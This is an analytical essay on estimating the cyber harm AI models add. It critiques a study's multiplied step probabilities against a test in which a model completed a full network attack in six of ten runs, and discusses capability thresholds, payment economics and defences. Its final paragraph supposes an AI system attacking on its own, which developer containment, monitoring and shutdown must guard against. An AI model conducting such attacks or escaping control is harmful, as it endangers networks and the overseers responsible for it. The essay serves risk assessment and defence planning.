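Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, ran into a different problem with multiplying steps. They wanted the chance that an attacker with a model like Claude Mythos Preview would take over a company's network. They took probabilities for each step from the SaferAI team's model of ransomware against small companies:

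0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The factors cover getting in, running code, gaining privileges, lateral movement, collecting data, sending it out and causing damage. But in AISI's test The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts, a rate about seven times as high.

Chance can't explain the gap. If the true success rate were 8.4%, the probability of six or more successes in ten attempts would be less than 1 in 10,000. The gap exists partly because the two numbers measure different tasks. The test starts with a foothold already in place and ends with control of the network, so it has no equivalent of the first and last factors. Dropping both raises the product to about 17%, but the success rate in the test is still about 3.5 times as high. The test network also had no defenders, who would make every step harder in a real company.

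Another possible cause is that the steps depend on each other. Suppose 60% of networks are so badly defended that all five steps of an attack always work, and the other 40% are so well defended that every step fails. Each step, studied separately, would work on 60% of networks. Multiplying those five figures gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%, but the whole attack succeeds on 60% of networks.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to attacks that have already passed the earlier steps. In this example, those probabilities are 60% for the first step and 100% for each of the others. Both research teams define their probabilities this way, but experts may find it hard to think in these terms and may instead give a figure for a typical attack. An attacker's skill also links the steps, because an AI model that can gain administrator privileges can probably also move between machines.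 Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect such links and leave this as an open question.

Ignoring the links can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose AI lets attackers breach a fifth of the well-defended networks, so that each step now works on 68% of networks instead of 60%. The true success rate of the whole attack rises from 60% to 68%, an increase of 13%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives a rise from about 8% to 15%, an increase of 87%. A step-by-step model can therefore greatly underestimate attackers' success rate and still overestimate the proportional increase from AI.

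### What the harm estimate counts

Anterola and colleagues use the 0.60 in their estimate of total harm. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (plausible range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that this would rise by $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview through an ordinary paid service.

Despite the sevenfold gap, replacing 0.60 with 0.084 would lower this total by only 23%, to about $52 billion, because 73% of the added harm comes from cheap, common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and attacks on small companies.

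The bottleneck matters more because it could shrink the largest item, the $19.2 billion from stolen passwords and hijacked accounts. Anterola and colleagues assume that each additional success costs the victim as much as before, but if thieves are short of money mules, many of the additional logins would go unused. Halving this item alone would remove almost $10 billion from the total.

They describe their inputs as illustrative guesses, and they chose the numbers so that the ten types of crime in their table add up to $500 billion. Some of the guesses are hard to believe. Their two ransomware categories imply about 125,000 successful attacks a year, whereas gangs claimed nearly 8,000 victims on leak sites in 2025. Leak sites miss many victims, but they would have to miss more than nine in ten for that estimate to be right.

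### Do crime figures say anything about catastrophes?

The people who worry most about AI and cyberattacks often have in mind something like an attack that cuts off power or water to millions. They could reasonably object that we learn little about such attacks from ransom payments, access prices and mule shortages. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and almost no ransomware attack comes close to either threshold.

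Rare events are also hard to learn about from experience. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2%. Expected harm would rise by $1 billion a year, more than all the ransoms traced in 2025. But the chance of ten years without such an attack would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the risk hadn't doubled.

The quantitative models don't solve this problem. The SaferAI team asked experts about average harm. It acknowledges that people are bad at judging extreme outcomes and that an entirely new kind of attack has no past rate to start from. Anterola and colleagues' starting figures include six attacks on infrastructure a year costing $3 billion each, but Britain's most expensive cyberattack, on Jaguar Land Rover, cost less than $3 billion.

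Crime figures provide evidence about the early steps of sabotage, because criminals take the same steps. The NCSC found that state hackers often enter through flaws that already have a fix, just as ransomware gangs do. If AI agents become good at taking over defended networks, the first signs will probably appear in ordinary crime, because it is much more common than sabotage.

The later steps differ because an attacker who wants to damage a power station usually has to cross from office computers to the systems that run the machinery, and then understand those systems well enough to cause lasting harm. Ransomware figures can't show how hard that is or how much AI helps. How far the harm spreads depends on the infrastructure as well as the attacker. *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), points out that shared software, data and AI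 models can carry a failure from one system to others not physically connected to it.

A finding that ransomware gangs are limited by the need to get paid is no reason to worry less about sabotage. But the size of a possible catastrophe isn't evidence that AI has already made one more likely.

### Capability thresholds

Some AI companies have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds in July 2026. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model adds enough expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic had dropped its cyber category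 in February 2026.

OpenAI's wording implies that finding and exploiting flaws is a bottleneck. That is plausible for spies and for thieves who rob hundreds of companies through one zero-day. Ordinary ransomware gangs don't seem to be short of flaws, since a surge in newly found ones had led to little extra exploitation by mid-2026. They may, however, be short of the labour to exploit them. A model that automated both finding and exploiting flaws would cross OpenAI's threshold whether or not it added enough harm to cross Google DeepMind's. There is a good case for a threshold based on ability, because a company that waits for evidence of harm will get it only after the harm has happened. The company should still say which attackers it has in mind.

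Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for stronger safeguards. A model would reach it by completing The Last Ones at all, on a fixed budget and with enough attempts to rule out a fluke. The test covers a whole attack, so nobody has to multiply guesses about individual steps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed it by the time the proposal appeared, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved a much harder test in every run, so the threshold no longer separates the leading models from one another. It would still be useful for downloadable models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

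Tests could also measure what seems to limit each kind of attacker. For criminals, they could count the hours of human work an attack still needs, including sorting the data and negotiating. For spies, they could measure how long the model can stay in a network where people are looking for it. Few tests cover persuasion, and ATT&CK has no category for laundering, so a model could become very good at recruiting money mules without crossing any of these thresholds.

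### Choosing defences

Patching helps against every kind of attacker, but how much it helps against criminals depends on what else limits them. The gang in the earlier examples had 50 footholds but time to extort only 20 companies. If faster patching closed 20 of those footholds, the gang would still have 30 and would still extort 20 companies. If AI did enough of the work for the gang to use all 50, the same patching would cut its victims from 50 to 30. Automating criminals' labour therefore makes patching more valuable, even if AI finds no new flaws. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that defenders were using AI to detect threats but not yet widely using it to fix weaknesses. If this reasoning is right, they should use it more for fixing weaknesses.

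Detection also works against all of these attackers. It may be the best option against spies, since a spy who wants to break into one particular ministry will keep trying until something works. The hackers who attacked Jaguar Land Rover were in its network for months, which gave defenders plenty of time to stop them.

Recovery matters most against saboteurs, who can't be bought off. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed that Jaguar Land Rover's production would return steadily to normal between 8 October and early January. At £108 million for a full week's lost output, that slow restart would cost about £700 million, more than the five-week shutdown itself. Halving the restart time would save about £350 million, not counting savings for suppliers. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend measures that limit how far damage spreads and let people step in, arguing that changes to AI models alone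 are seldom the most effective defences for infrastructure.

Rules against paying ransoms don't stop spies or saboteurs, and AI may weaken their effect on criminals. If an attack costs a gang $5,000 in labour and $439 for the foothold, and the average payment is $366,000, the gang makes money as long as more than 1.5% of victims pay. If AI cuts the labour cost to $100, that threshold falls to about 0.15%. Almost every victim would then have to obey a ban to make such attacks unprofitable.

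The change matters more for small companies. At $10,000 per payment, a gang doing the work by hand would need 54% of victims to pay to break even. That threshold protects most small companies even without a payment rule. With AI doing the work, the gang would need only about 5% to pay. A payment rule could still help by pushing the rate below that, but nearly all victims would have to refuse to pay.

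Action against money launderers helps most with bank fraud and large cryptocurrency thefts. It helps less with ransomware, and not at all with attackers who don't want money.

Safeguards on AI models can affect all the steps of an attack at once, but they work best against the least capable attackers. Anterola and colleagues assume that restricting a model to vetted customers would cut low-skilled criminals' use of it to 0.1% of what it would be with public access. They assume the most capable states' use would fall only to 9%, because a state can pose as a legitimate company. These numbers are guesses, though the direction is plausible. Vetting would therefore work better against common crime than against the spies and saboteurs who gain most from uplift in access and control. It also wouldn't stop attackers from using downloadable models that are good enough for the job.

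Vetting customers can't stop an AI system that acts on its own. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model used only by its developer adds less than $10 million a year in harm, but they count only misuse by staff, break-ins and theft of the model, not attacks by the model itself. Keeping a model inside the company protects against those attacks only if the company can also contain the model, monitor it and shut it down.
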